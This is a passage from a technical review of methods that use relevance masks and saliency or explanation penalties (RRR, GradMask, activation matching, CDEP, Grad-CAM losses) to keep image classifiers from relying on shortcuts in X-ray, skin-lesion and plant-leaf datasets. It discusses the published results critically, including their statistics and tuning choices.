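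$$\ell + \big\lVert (1-M)\,\nabla_x s_1 \big\rVert_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell + \big\lVert (1-M)\,\nabla_x |s_1 - s_0| \big\rVert_2 .$$

The paper gives both losses without a penalty weight, although later experiments with the method include $\lambda$. The second loss, the "contrast" version, restrains only the gap between the two outputs, because a change in the input that moves both equally does not affect the diagnosis. It also closes the single-logit loophole.

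The double bars stand for the length of the gradient vector, without the square that RRR uses. In the two-feature model of lung and marker, replacing $\lambda w_2^2$ with $\lambda |w_2|$ gives best weights of $w_1 = \lambda/2$ and $w_2 = 1 - \lambda$ for any $\lambda$ up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the marker's weight is exactly zero, while the squared penalty leaves both weights at 0.33. The unsquared penalty can remove the marker's weight entirely because its pull stays constant as the gradient shrinks, instead of fading as the squared penalty's does.

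Simpson and colleagues tested the contrast version on four tasks, with 20 random seeds each:

| Task | Training images | Test AUC, no penalty | Test AUC, GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 |
| Pancreas tumour | 128 | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 |
| Brain tumour | 128 | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 |
| Heart | 64 | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 |

The method can improve test accuracy by 1–3% according to the abstract, and by 1–4% according to the main text. Neither mentions the fall on brain tumours, which is the clearest effect in the table. If the 20 runs are independent, that fall is almost 4 times its standard error, while the gain on livers is 2.7 times its standard error and the other two gains are just over 1 times theirs. The average change over the four tasks is about +0.005.

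The choice of dataset size probably also makes the method look better than it is. The researchers tried between 64 and 512 training images and found the first signs of improvement at 64 to 128, which are the sizes they report. They did not test the case that motivated the work, in which a hospital artefact predicts the label in training but not afterwards.

### Datasets with a reversed shortcut

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) set a harder test, and all four GradMask authors took part. The team built three datasets in which a shortcut predicts one class during training and the opposite class at test time. They started from the common assumption that a misplaced saliency map is a sign of poor generalisation. If so, training that corrects the map should also improve generalisation.

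The task in the synthetic dataset is to tell whether an image contains one cross or two. The crosses can be anywhere, but in the training images a small box in a bottom corner also reveals the answer, because it is on the left for one cross and on the right for two. The corners are swapped in the validation and test images. There are 500 training images. The mask covers the crosses plus a margin whose width the researchers tuned.

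The site-shifted dataset mixes chest X-rays from the NIH with others from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The task is to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the diseased patients come from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the validation and test sets reverse these proportions. Each set contains equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and equal numbers from each site. The mask is a circle, not an expert's annotation, and it excludes the edges of the image, where the researchers had seen differences between the hospitals. It cannot exclude everything that identifies the hospital, since Zech and colleagues could do so from most regions of an X-ray.

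In the view-shifted dataset the task is to detect pneumonia, and the masks are boxes that radiologists drew around the affected areas. The shortcut is the direction of the X-ray beam, from front to back (AP) or back to front (PA). In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases have one view, and in the validation and test sets 90% have the other.

A classifier that used only the site would have an AUC of 0.90 in training and 0.10 at test time. The same holds for the view if the split of views among healthy images is the reverse of that among diseased ones. A test AUC well below 0.5 therefore means that the network is relying on a shortcut whose correlation with the label has reversed.

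### Five ways to use a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with five methods that use the mask in training, including RRR and the contrast version of GradMask. They first changed the network's early layers because the standard ones gave saliency maps too noisy to use.

Another method is to train on masked images and test on whole ones. The researchers shuffled the pixels outside the mask each time the network saw an image. This destroys shapes in the irrelevant region but keeps its range of brightness, so the network can't learn to use a black border as a new cue.

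Activation matching, which the paper introduces under the name ActDiff, shows the network both the original image $x$ and a shuffled copy $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \,\lVert h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $h$ is the network's internal representation just before classification. When the second term is small, scrambling the irrelevant region barely changes what reaches the classifier. Unlike a gradient penalty, this compares two quite different images. The adversarial method has a similar aim but measures the difference with a second network, which learns to tell from $h$ whether the image was shuffled. The classifier trains at the same time to make the two cases indistinguishable.

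To score localisation, the researchers kept the most salient pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computed their IoU with the mask. They did this for input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion hides one square of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

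The size of the mask strongly affects the IoU. If a mask covers a share $f$ of the image, picking the same number of pixels at random gives an IoU of about $f/(2-f)$. This is 0.05 when the mask covers a tenth of the image and 0.33 when it covers half, so scores from the circular masks and the pneumonia boxes are not comparable.

### AUC and localisation

On the crosses, the ordinary network's AUC fell to about 0, as expected for a network that uses only the box. Networks trained with activation matching or the adversarial method learned to count crosses, although the adversarial method converged slowly. GradMask and RRR avoided the shortcut but trained unstably and never reached the best performance. Across all the runs, higher IoU went with higher AUC. Even here, the network trained on masked images was an exception, since it generalised well while its maps still highlighted the box.

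The X-ray results are averages over 10 seeds. In both tables, "shift" means the test data reverse the shortcut, and "no shift" means neither the training nor the test data contain the correlation.

**Enlarged heart, site shift**

| Method | AUC, shift | IoU of input gradient, shift | IoU of integrated gradients, shift | AUC, no shift | IoU of integrated gradients, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
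| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

**Pneumonia, view shift**

| Method | AUC, shift | IoU of input gradient, shift | IoU of integrated gradients, shift | AUC, no shift | IoU of integrated gradients, no shift |
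|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The results on the site data give some support for the expected link between better maps and higher AUC. Activation matching and GradMask improved the maps a great deal and the AUC slightly. However, training on masked images gave the largest gain in AUC, even though its input-gradient map was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. Without the site shift, GradMask still improved the map but left the AUC almost unchanged.

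On the view data, IoU and AUC are no longer linked. Activation matching raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but lowered the IoU on all three kinds of map. (One passage in the paper reports a minor increase in IoU, which contradicts the paper's table.) GradMask had the best input-gradient map, with an IoU of 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Its IoU advantage was also largely limited to the map that its loss trains, since with occlusion its IoU was 0.08, the same as ordinary training.

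Viviano and colleagues conclude that models that generalise better do not reliably have better saliency maps, and they doubt that the maps can be used to diagnose overfitting. Across the six averages in each table, the correlation between AUC and the IoU of the input gradient is about 0.4 for the site shift and −0.2 for the view shift. Six points are too few to estimate either correlation reliably, but the individual counterexamples are large enough to show that neither AUC nor IoU can be used as a substitute for the other.

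### What raised the AUC under the view shift

It is less certain that activation matching caused the jump from 0.20 to 0.68. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated their search for $\lambda$ with a much lower minimum. The selected value was about $10^{-12}$, with an AUC of 0.71. They suggest that the penalty is so strong with small masks that even a tiny $\lambda$ regularises the model. That is hard to accept, because the arithmetic that neural networks normally use keeps only about seven significant digits, so a term that small would usually be lost in rounding.

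The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more likely cause. It was about $10^{-5}$ in that run and about $10^{-2}$ for ordinary training. With a negligible $\lambda$ and a moderate learning rate, activation matching gave nearly the same AUC as ordinary training on the site data, both with the shift (0.71 and 0.70) and without it (0.93 for both). On the view data without a shift, a negligible $\lambda$ and a low learning rate gave 0.61, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training. The results therefore differed much only where the learning rate was low. However, the search for ordinary training could have chosen an equally low rate and did not, which counts against this explanation.

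When training stops may also matter. The main results come from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best AUC on validation data that reverse the shortcut. In a further experiment, where the validation data had the same skew as the training data, activation matching scored 0.33 on the view-shifted test set, with the same learning rate and a similar $\lambda$. A network that trains slowly may pass through a stage where it has learned something about pneumonia but does not yet depend heavily on the view, and choosing the epoch on reversed validation data would favour that stage.

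This weakens the evidence that activation matching in particular protects against the view shortcut. The saliency map is still an unreliable test of generalisation, because the networks with an AUC of 0.68 had poor maps, whatever the reason for their AUC.

### The penalty weight and the poor result for RRR

RRR did no better than ordinary training under the view shift and much worse under the site shift. These results may partly reflect how the researchers chose $\lambda$. For every penalty, they searched between 0.0001 and 10, using one seed, and kept the value with the best AUC on the reversed validation data. For RRR, that value was 0.0001, the lowest allowed, on both shifted datasets. For GradMask, it was 0.385 for the site shift and 6.57 for the view shift.

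At 0.0001 the penalty probably had almost no effect, since RRR's maps and its AUC under the view shift were nearly the same as those of ordinary training. Its low AUC of 0.57 under the site shift therefore probably has another cause, such as its different learning rate or the large variation between seeds (standard deviation 0.09).

The search range may have excluded the values of $\lambda$ that RRR needs, although the paper does not test this. Ross and colleagues used $\lambda = 1000$ in most of their experiments, a hundred times the maximum here. On the synthetic crosses, where RRR did avoid the shortcut, the search chose 7.56, near the top of the range. For the same $\lambda$, GradMask's penalty is also stronger when gradients are small, because a gradient of length 0.01 contributes 0.01 to GradMask's penalty but only 0.0001 to RRR's, which squares it. RRR's gradient is close to zero when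 a two-class network gives both classes similar probabilities, as it usually does when training begins.

Other evidence suggests that a stronger penalty would not have helped. If it had, the search should have moved towards 10, but it moved towards 0.0001. In the experiment with skewed validation data, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 for every method, and RRR still scored slightly below ordinary training, with 0.59 against 0.64 on the site data and 0.36 against 0.37 on the view data. The value 1000 also does not transfer directly, because these images have 50,176 pixels instead of 784 and the network is much deeper.

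Both patterns could occur if all the tested values of $\lambda$ were too small. Differences in the results would then be mostly noise, and the lowest value could do best by chance. Runs with $\lambda$ at 100 or 1000 would show whether they were too small. Without those runs, the experiment shows that RRR is hard to tune on X-rays, which the authors themselves say of the saliency-based methods, but not that a well-tuned version fails.

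Reversed validation data are often unavailable in practice. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ on data from a different environment, where background features are likely to differ, and note that this doesn't require knowing which feature is the shortcut. With skewed validation data, all the methods had a much lower AUC on the test set than on the validation set. Training on masked images, which has no $\lambda$ to set, had the highest test AUC on both datasets, at 0.78 on the site data and 0.43 on the view data.

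### Shortcuts inside the mask

Viviano and colleagues give two main reasons why a mask might fail. The confounding feature may lie inside the mask, where the penalty does not apply. The network may also learn a filter from pixels inside the mask that responds to similar patterns outside it, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. They add that the relation between maps and generalisation could be stronger elsewhere, because they used small datasets, severe shifts and only medical images.

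The view shift fits the first reason well. When the researchers compared average images of the two classes, the lungs, shoulders and torso all differed strongly. A box around the pneumonia therefore contains information about the view, and no choice of region would remove it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. These cues are even harder to exclude because they are properties of the whole image.

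Masks can also leave out real evidence. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise five conditions in 93,203 PadChest images, with different parts of the images removed. Networks trained and tested without the lungs, or anything else in a box around them, still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where their AUC was close to chance for some conditions.

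Part of this must come from shortcuts, but not all of it. An enlarged heart is visible outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can lie beyond the edge of a precise mask. When Sourget and colleagues widened the lung masks, the AUC rose again. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks trained on masked images. Tight lung masks lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and looser masks recovered part of the loss. The best F1 score, 0.539, came from whole images. Some of that advantage may come from shortcuts, since the test images came from the same data as the training images.

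The result depends on the organ. For glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye, Sourget and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.68 with whole images, 0.78 with only the disc, and 0.58 with the disc removed. Relevance masks are much safer to use when a disease has one well-defined location.

### RRR on images from other hospitals

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, provide a more direct test of RRR with lung masks. They used X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. In one experiment, they added a triangle, circle or square to the background of each training image to indicate its class. They tested with the same shapes, without shapes and with misleading shapes. In two other experiments, on COVID-19 and tuberculosis, they added nothing to the images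 and tested on images from sources not used in training.

The paper's own method, ISNet, penalises a different kind of map, produced by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs according to their contributions. The comparison also includes a two-stage system that uses one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The table gives the F1 score averaged over classes.

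| Method | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes | COVID-19, outside images | Tuberculosis, outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| ISNet (LRP penalty) | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Cut out lungs, then classify | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.576 |

RRR removed most of the dependence on the shapes, but it still classified poorly without them. It scored 0.458 on images without shapes, below the 0.546 of an ordinary network trained on such images. On images from outside the training sources, RRR helped with tuberculosis but made no difference to COVID-19. On tuberculosis images from the training sources, where the shortcut still works, it scored 0.839, while the ordinary network scored above 0.985.

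ISNet's results suggest that the lung masks contained enough information and that RRR did not fully use it. The weak point may be the input gradient, which measures only the effect of tiny input changes and is noisier in the deep network used in these experiments than in the small network of Ross and colleagues. The results call for some caution because they come from a single research group comparing its own method with others.

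A classifier trained on masked images can perform poorly on whole ones. When Bassi and colleagues removed the first network from their two-stage system and gave the classifier whole X-rays, its F1 score on the COVID-19 task dropped from 0.645 to 0.217. Viviano and colleagues had also given whole X-rays to a network trained on masked images, with much better results. This may be because they shuffled the pixels outside the mask instead of erasing them, so the network saw ordinary pixel values there during training.

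### Penalties on Grad-CAM heatmaps

Most of the medical studies from 2026 penalise a coarser map called Grad-CAM. It weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of a class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heatmap of where the evidence for that class lies.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used Grad-CAM with boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays from Vietnam. Their penalty keeps the top half of the heatmap's cells, $H^+$, and measures the share that falls outside the boxes:

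$$L = \ell + \lambda \left( 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} H^+_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} H^+_{ij}} \right).$$

The heatmap does not have to fill a radiologist's box, since these boxes often include a good deal of healthy tissue. The researchers trained 224 models, covering seven diseases, several versions of the loss and values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1. As $\lambda$ rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the results became more variable, with accuracy falling on a few tasks but not on most.

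Localisation improved by one measure and worsened by two. The share of total heat inside the boxes rose with $\lambda$, but the share of the hottest cells inside them fell, as did the number of boxes the heatmap touched. The fall in the share of the hottest cells is strange, because the penalty is supposed to increase it, but the formula may be the reason. The paper defines $H^+$ as containing only zeros and ones, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and the penalty gives no gradient. The code presumably uses a smoother version, which would not necessarily increase the same share.

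The choice of output affected the heatmaps more than accuracy. Penalties on the difference between two logits concentrated the heat inside the boxes better than penalties on the difference between probabilities. Penalties on the diseased-class logit alone did poorly on every localisation measure. This result agrees with the theoretical objection to single logits, but the experiment does not show that the loophole caused it.

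In October 2026, Faruqui and Dubey's *Learning from the Right Regions* extended the method to images with several abnormalities. They computed a separate heatmap for each abnormality and compared it only with that abnormality's boxes. Their penalty uses the heatmap's actual values above a threshold, so unlike the earlier one, it provides a gradient. They trained one convolutional network and three transformers with eleven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

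| Network | Heat inside boxes, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | F1, $\lambda=0$ | F1, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Most of the improvement in the heatmaps occurs at the smallest penalty, while the F1 score barely changes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in F1 may be noise. Both training and scoring use Grad-CAM, and Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better scores do not establish that the network relies on the marked regions. Neither of their papers tests on a dataset whose shortcuts differ from those in the training data, so the effect on generalisation is unknown.

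Other versions relax or replace the penalty. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, apply it only when the average heat outside the anatomy exceeds the average inside, so the network can still use context. They fix $\lambda$ at 0.1 for all datasets and report better classification on eight of them. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, train a second network to distinguish heatmaps from real lung masks, and train the classifier to produce heatmaps that the second network cannot distinguish from the masks. This pushes heatmaps towards the shape of the lungs, even when the disease occupies only a small part of the lungs.

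### Plausible heatmaps and wrong diagnoses

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured plausibility and fidelity separately on brain tumour scans. Their training loss, which uses no masks, encourages the heatmap to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of heat inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, and accuracy changed little, from 93.6% to 94.9%.

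They tested the heatmaps' fidelity by altering pixels in order of importance. With the new loss, restoring the most important pixels to a blank image raised the class probability faster, which is better, but deleting them from the real image lowered it more slowly, which is worse. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 with and without the new loss. Earlier research had shown that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset, so a heatmap centred on the tumour could be more plausible but less faithful.

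In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether a plausible heatmap indicates a correct diagnosis. They trained two ordinary classifiers on NIH X-rays, without a mask penalty, and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each positive diagnosis, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They then checked how well this measurement separated correct diagnoses from false alarms.

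For the convolutional network, the AUC of this test was 0.484 at the NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, which is about chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. It made the detector worse in Hanoi, because a more concentrated heatmap had been a slight sign of error at the NIH but was a sign of a correct diagnosis in Hanoi.

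Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which conditions the network diagnosed at each hospital. Their measure is also coarse, since it counts heat anywhere in the chest as plausible, even in the wrong lung. They attribute confident false alarms to something in the chest that resembles disease, which the heatmap correctly highlights. That explanation still applies with finer masks.

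## Skin photographs and plant leaves with a known artefact

In two studies from 2020, one on photographs of skin lesions and the other on images of sugar beet leaves, researchers first identified an artefact that a classifier could exploit and then made masks to exclude it. A radiologist, by contrast, can outline a tumour without knowing which shortcuts a scan contains. Masks that exclude a known artefact take little work to make, because a program can often find the artefact in every image.

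### Coloured patches in skin photographs

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions that researchers use to train cancer classifiers. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used 21,654 of them, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. Ranking the images only by whether they contain a patch would give an AUC of about 0.75.

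The researchers made the masks automatically. The standard SLIC algorithm divided each photograph into segments of similar colour, and a patch usually ended up in its own segment. A program then selected the segments whose average colour was far from the typical skin tone of white patients. In the notation used here, $M = 0$ on those segments and 1 everywhere else. No dermatologist had to draw masks, but the rule can miss a patch close to skin colour and would need a different reference colour for darker skin.

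### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, penalises a score from contextual decomposition instead of the input gradient. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* for networks that process text, and Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended it to image classifiers in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*.

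The method splits the value of every unit in the network into two parts. The part $\beta$ comes from a chosen region, such as the patch, and $\gamma$ comes from everything else. At the input, $\beta$ contains the region's pixels and $\gamma$ the remaining ones. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ multiplies each part by $W$ and divides the bias in proportion to the results:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b .$$

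A ReLU then gives the region whatever it would produce alone, and the rest of the image gets the remainder:

$$\beta'' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta'), \qquad \gamma'' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta' + \gamma') - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta') .$$

The two parts always add up to the unit's actual value. Suppose a unit has a weight of 3 on the patch, a weight of 1 on the lesion and a bias of −2, and both inputs equal 1. The patch contributes 3 and the lesion 1, so the patch gets three quarters of the bias. This leaves $\beta' = 1.5$ for the patch and $\gamma' = 0.5$ for the lesion. The ReLU changes neither, and they add up to the unit's value of 2.

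CDEP adds the size of the patch's final score to the loss, after a softmax has put the scores on the scale of probabilities:

$$L = \ell + \lambda \sum_n \big\lVert \beta(x_n) - t_n \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where the target $t_n$ is zero for a patch. Other targets are possible, so the same loss can also encourage the use of a feature.

A contribution differs from a gradient most clearly when a cue saturates. Suppose the patch enters the score as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$, so a gradient penalty does not discourage the network from using the patch. Contextual decomposition gives the patch a contribution of $2 - 1 = 1$, which is how much the score would drop without the patch. A patch that is either present or absent could easily produce this flat response.

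Under these rules, the patch's contribution can also be zero when its gradient is not. Suppose a unit that signals cancer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where the lesion gives $x_1 = 2$ and the patch gives $x_2 = 1$. The patch lowers the unit's value from 2 to 1, but its contribution is zero because the patch alone would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is −1, which would reveal the effect. A network trained on skin photographs could use the patch this way, because the patch is evidence against cancer. Neither example shows what training does, but a low score on either measure does not prove that the network ignores the patch.

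Rieger and colleagues preferred contextual decomposition partly because it scores groups of pixels together. They demonstrated this on coloured digits, where each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing. No relevance mask can separate colour from shape in these images, since both are in the same pixels. CDEP penalised randomly chosen single pixels, because one pixel shows colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while RRR left it at 0.2%. On Decoy MNIST, where a mask can isolate the shortcut, RRR reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%.

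### CDEP's results on skin lesions

For the skin task, the researchers retrained only the last, fully connected layers of VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on everyday photographs. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
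| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but by a small margin. Discarding the patched photographs gave half of CDEP's gain in AUC and more than half of its gain in F1. Discarding them requires no penalty and no $\lambda$, but it removes half of the benign images.

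The table also gives little evidence on whether CDEP made the network ignore the patches. If half of the benign test images have a patch, the AUC on all images is the average of the AUC for telling cancers from unpatched benign lesions and the AUC for telling them from patched ones. The second works out at about 0.99 without a penalty, 0.99 with CDEP and 0.98 for the network that never saw a patch in training. Patched photographs may therefore be easy to recognise as benign for reasons other than the patch. The dataset has no images of a malignant lesion beside a patch, which is the dangerous case.

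After training with the penalty, Grad-CAM heatmaps showed the patches as less important. This is some separate evidence that the network relied on them less, because CDEP does not train these heatmaps directly. Heo and colleagues later reported weak results for CDEP on the same skin and plant data.

RRR's low scores cannot support Rieger and colleagues' conclusion that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, because slow training alone might explain its AUC of 0.75. RRR needed so much memory that they cut the batch size to 16. Larger learning rates made the loss overflow, so they used $10^{-5}$, a thousandth of the rate for the skin task's other networks. They could not search widely for better settings, and they report no unpenalised network trained at $10^{-5}$.

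### Time and memory

According to Rieger and colleagues, CDEP is "often orders of magnitude faster" than recent gradient-based methods and uses much less memory. Contextual decomposition costs about as much as a forward pass and requires no second derivatives. Their own measurements on Decoy MNIST point the other way for RRR:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 |
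| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 |

The claim is more plausible for large networks with frozen early layers, as in the skin task, because CDEP needs no gradients for frozen layers, while RRR must still compute derivatives back to the pixels. The paper gives no timings for this case, but Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024) measured RRR on VGG16 in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*. Training ran at 2.6 steps per second with RRR and 12.1 without it, and used 9.7 GB of memory compared with 4.4. The slowdown of almost five times is about double what one would expect from Etmann's count of operations.

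### Agar in the plant images

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. The dataset has 504 images of healthy leaves and 1,906 of infected ones, and about half of the infected samples showed no visible spots. They trained one network on ordinary colour images and another on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow wavelength bands from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, including some invisible to the eye.

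The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%. The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task, so they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for every test image and clustered the heatmaps by similarity. The heatmaps covered large areas of the leaf for healthy samples, but highlighted the agar for infected ones, even where the leaf had obvious spots. The team then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. This measurement makes the case that the network relied on the agar much stronger than the heatmaps alone do, because it shows that the agar carried information about the label.

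A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a diagnosis. This single decision supplied all the masks, with $M = 1$ on leaf tissue and 0 elsewhere. The penalty follows RRR but differentiates with respect to $h$, the output of the last convolutional layer, instead of the pixels:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big( (1 - M_{nd})\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}} \sum_k c_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2 .$$

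The weights $c_k$ compensate for the unequal class sizes. The penalty is not strictly an input-gradient penalty. Each cell of $h$ also summarises a wide area of the image, so a cell over the leaf's edge can contain information about the agar, and the mask would leave that cell unpenalised.

Penalising only the pixels has a related weakness. Zhang, Williams and Toni trained networks on chest X-rays with text tags in the corners. In their example images, the tags could reappear in the activations of deeper layers even when the network was trained with RRR.

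The researchers set $\lambda$ to 20 for the hyperspectral network by inspecting its heatmaps. With this value, the heatmaps were concentrated on the leaf and often highlighted individual disease spots, but this is weak evidence because they had chosen $\lambda$ on that basis. Accuracy on altered test images is more informative. All the original images had the confounded agar, so the researchers replaced the background in the hyperspectral test images with a uniform average.

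| Test images | Balanced accuracy, no penalty | Balanced accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The unpenalised network dropped to chance under one replacement but kept much of its accuracy under the other, so the size of the penalty's benefit depends heavily on how one removes the shortcut. The penalised network did better both times but still lost 8 to 13 percentage points compared with the original images. This may mean that it still used the agar a little, or that uniform backgrounds reduce the accuracy of a network trained without them.

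The penalty did not work properly for the colour images. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none produced acceptable heatmaps in all five training runs. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images lack. A penalty on the rest of the image cannot make up for a relevant region that contains little usable evidence.

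### Predicting, explaining, correcting and retraining

Schramowski and colleagues present the plant study as an example of explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model through its explanations. One round of the general procedure runs as follows:

1. The program selects an image, and the current model predicts its label.
2. An explanation method, such as Grad-CAM or LIME, shows which parts of the image mattered.
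3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is not, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program turns these marks into a mask for the gradient penalty, or into counterexamples, and retrains the model.

The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the user runs out of time. A counterexample is a copy of the image with the same label but with the marked pixels randomised or replaced. This method works with any kind of model because it changes only the training data. On images of clothing with grey squares in the corners, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as RRR.

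The plant study tested only part of this loop. The physiologist inspected the explanations once and gave one rule for all the images, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. They acknowledge that it is not yet known how many rounds a real user would need.

The team also applied RRR to a public photo collection in which many horse pictures have a source tag in the bottom left corner. The tag disappeared from the saliency maps, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the test images contain the same tags.

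### RBR and influence functions

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues proposed RBR, a variant of RRR, in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021). They object that an input gradient treats the trained model as fixed, while the shortcut entered the model through its training data. RBR therefore draws on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. Computing an influence function in full requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. RBR omits this matrix and keeps the mixed derivative of the loss, taken first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the input. It multiplies this derivative by the input gradient, squares the product and sums it over the irrelevant region.

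The multiplication makes RBR's penalty very sensitive to scale. In a linear model with squared error that already fits an example, the mixed derivative and the input gradient are both proportional to the shortcut's weight. RBR squares their product, so its penalty grows with the fourth power of that weight, while RRR's grows with the square.

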